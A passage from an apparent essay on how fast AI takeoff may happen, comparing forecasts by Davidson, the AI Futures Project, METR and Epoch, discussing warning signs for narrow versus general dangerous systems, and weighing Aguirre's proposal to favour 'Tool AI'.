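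Yudkowsky replied that he already had something like this in mind, which was why he expected AI to have little effect on economic output until it could bypass the human economy entirely. Until then, he expected companies to build mostly human businesses with one job for AI, take the profits and not try anything more ambitious. He also thought it was a mistake to treat human culture as a unique event. He said that complicated systems often have thresholds, and that AI only looks smoother because its history hasn't happened yet.

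They could both be right about different periods. While people still do the jobs AI can't, the slowest of those jobs limits how much a new AI ability can speed things up, as the bottleneck calculation for AI research showed. That limit disappears when AI can do the last of them. Ngo's argument is therefore a good reason to expect gradual effects from a narrow system, which always needs people to do the rest of the work, but a much weaker reason to expect them from a general system that can do the remaining jobs itself.

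### Forecasts of how long takeoff will last

AI Impacts said it would take the idea of runaway self-improvement more seriously if quantitative models suggested very fast growth. Several researchers have since built such models. Tom Davidson's 2023 model gives a median estimate of about three years to go from AI that could do 20% of people's cognitive work to AI that could do all of it.

The model works with "effective compute", which counts better software as if it were extra hardware:

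effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

As AI automates more of the research, software efficiency rises faster, so the next stage of automation comes sooner. Suppose full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation, and effective compute grows tenfold a year. Going from 20% to full automation then takes four years. If AI doubles the pace of growth after two years, to tenfold every six months, it takes three.

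With Davidson's settings, his model predicts that AI will first be able to do all cognitive work in 2040. Computing power and software both improved faster than he expected, and AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that, with updated data, the same model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a related model from Epoch AI, gives 2034 with its median settings.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, divides takeoff into stages. The first is an "Automated Coder", an AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The next is an AI whose "research taste", or skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, matches the best human researcher's. The last is superintelligence. The order matters because an AI that automates coding but has poor research taste will soon run short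 of computing power for its experiments, and writing code faster won't help much.

In the median case, if only research taste improved after that, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the last. But the doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations, and growing supplies of computing power can keep progress going in the others.

| Forecast | What it measures | Result |
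| --- | --- | --- |
| Davidson, 2023 | From AI that could do 20% of cognitive work to 100% | Median of about 3 years |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | From an Automated Coder to superintelligence | Eli Lifland: 30% chance within 1 year, 60% within 3 |
| METR, February 2026 | When AI does over 99% of AI research and development | Median of late 2032 |
| AI Futures Project, mid-2026 | When the Automated Coder arrives | About 2028 by its simplest method, with Daniel Kokotajlo's estimates |

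METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses a model with eight parameters, partly in response to the complexity of the AI Futures model, which has 33. According to the note, changing just one of those 33, which controls whether AI's progress on long tasks speeds up, could move the Automated Coder's projected arrival from 2028 to 2049. METR made deliberately conservative assumptions, and most of its simulations still ended with 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035.

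Since December 2025, the AI Futures Project has moved its forecast for the start of takeoff earlier. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The mid-2026 update moved the forecasts slightly earlier again, but lowered the chance of a very fast takeoff because the previous version had left out the time it takes to train a new model with each software improvement.

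One simple method in that update starts from how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made them twice as fast, that the extra speed was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to working 20 times as fast. The extra speed, which is the multiple minus one, then has to grow from 1 to 19. This takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in the spring of 2028. If AI was making programmers only 1.2 times as fast, reaching the Automated Coder would take about 33 months.

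According to AI Futures Project, two other methods, based on revenue and on the length of tasks AI can do, gave similar dates. The agreement is mildly encouraging, but the same people chose the numbers for all three methods and acknowledge they may have been biased towards their existing views.

In the AI Futures model, simulations in which coding is automated early also tend to have fast takeoffs. Kokotajlo isn't sure this is right, because a later takeoff would give companies more time to build up computing power, and whatever method finally worked could then use all of it at once. People who think AI is still missing an important insight worry about a similar situation.

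These models forecast how quickly AI will take over AI research, or all cognitive work. None of them includes a separate narrow route to danger. Someone who believes in that route should expect danger somewhat sooner than these models suggest, for the reason given in the first model above.

### What would give warning

Which measurements are useful depends on what arrives first.

| What arrives first | What to watch | Why the warning could fail |
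| --- | --- | --- |
| A narrow system for a decisive task | Results on that task against current defences; purchases of specialised data and equipment | The project may be secret, and nobody knows exactly where the dangerous level is |
| A general system that improves gradually | How much AI speeds up programmers; AI revenue; the length of tasks AI can do; the pace of AI research | Companies keep the best data private |
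| A general system that overtakes narrow ones | General models' scores at tasks where specialised systems still lead | People may measure only the best system |
| A general system based on a missing insight | AI that learns from very little data, or keeps learning while it works | The first version may look worse than existing models |

The second row has the most data. Kokotajlo said in December 2025 that AI revenue growing fourfold or more in 2026 would be evidence for an earlier start, and twofold or less would be evidence for a later one. Revenue is easy to measure but depends on prices and on how many chips a company uses to serve customers. How much AI speeds up programmers is more relevant but harder to measure, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

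METR measures AI by task length. It times skilled people on a set of tasks and finds how long a task can take them before AI becomes likely to fail. Longer tasks are more expensive to create and time, and Kokotajlo worried that METR would have to give up on this measure by 2027. It would then be hard to tell whether AI was still improving at a steady rate or had started to speed up sharply.

Economic output is a late signal of takeoff on any of these routes. Christiano's test requires several years of faster growth before it gives a result, and a narrow weapon might not affect output until somebody used it.

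Under the overtaking model, continuing to test general models on tasks they still do badly would be a low-effort precaution. In the example, general reasoning scores only 8 in year 3, when narrow methods score 27, but its score has already doubled three times. Most of the warning period has passed by the time a general model holds the record. Chess ratings without tools are a harmless case to practise on, and predicting the effects of a change to a virus would be a more important one.

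A missing insight would be the hardest to detect. AI Futures Project considers learning on the job and learning from little data the two most plausible limits of current AI, so unusual progress at either would be worth investigating, even in an otherwise unimpressive system. Still, Byrnes expects the whole process to take at most two years from the first impressive result, and governments would have trouble reacting in that time.

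For narrow systems, the best evidence of a harmful project may be the purchases and recruitment it needs. Defenders can also build their own version of the tool first to find out what it can do.

### Choosing the order

People can influence which system comes first, and some want to. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes that governments stop the development of autonomous general AI that is smarter than people, and that developers build powerful "Tool AI" instead. It attributes the danger to the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system with only one or two of these properties can be very capable and still leave people in control. For example, an excellent protein predictor doesn't plan anything, and a chatbot that needs constant supervision can't do much alone.

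His main proposal is a legal limit on the computing power anyone can use to train or run an AI. He thinks governments could enforce it through the few companies that make the specialised chips. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would also be strictly liable for any harm, while developers of weaker or more specialised systems would have some protection.

The two-route model gives a rough idea of the trade-off. Suppose the limits cut the general system's arrival rate from 10% to 1% a year, and the money this frees raises the narrow system's rate from 3% to 5%. The median wait until danger grows from 5.3 years to 11.6, but the narrow system now comes first five times in six. In the overtaking model, slowing the growth of general reasoning from 100% to 30% a year delays the crossing from year 5 to about year 18.

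So Aguirre's plan would probably give people more time, but it would also make the narrow danger the more likely one. He accepts that tools would still be disruptive and need careful management, but thinks people can govern those risks as they govern other powerful technologies. That seems right for most tools, but less convincing for a program that designs pathogens, which can be extremely dangerous without autonomy or generality because its owner supplies both. His plan would need strict rules for that kind of tool as well, and a limit on computing power might not be enough, since specialised models can be fairly small.

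Tools can also be combined into a more general system. Aguirre suggests combining them into larger systems that people oversee, much as Drexler suggests combining services. The more of the coordination AI takes over, the closer the combined system comes to the general agent Aguirre wants to prevent.

Some companies already aim for superhuman ability in a single field. Harmonic, a start-up whose systems write proofs that a computer can check, calls its goal "mathematical superintelligence". In November 2025 Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, announced a team to build what he called "humanist superintelligence", with medical diagnosis among its first targets. These projects have narrow aims but rely heavily on large learned models, so they benefit from progress in general AI and may contribute to it.

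In late 2026, funding narrow systems would not be enough to make them arrive first. General models already exist and lead at most of the tasks that AI companies care about, and any company that stopped improving them would expect its rivals to continue. Without limits on general models that apply to everyone, more money for specialised systems would mainly add a second source of danger.
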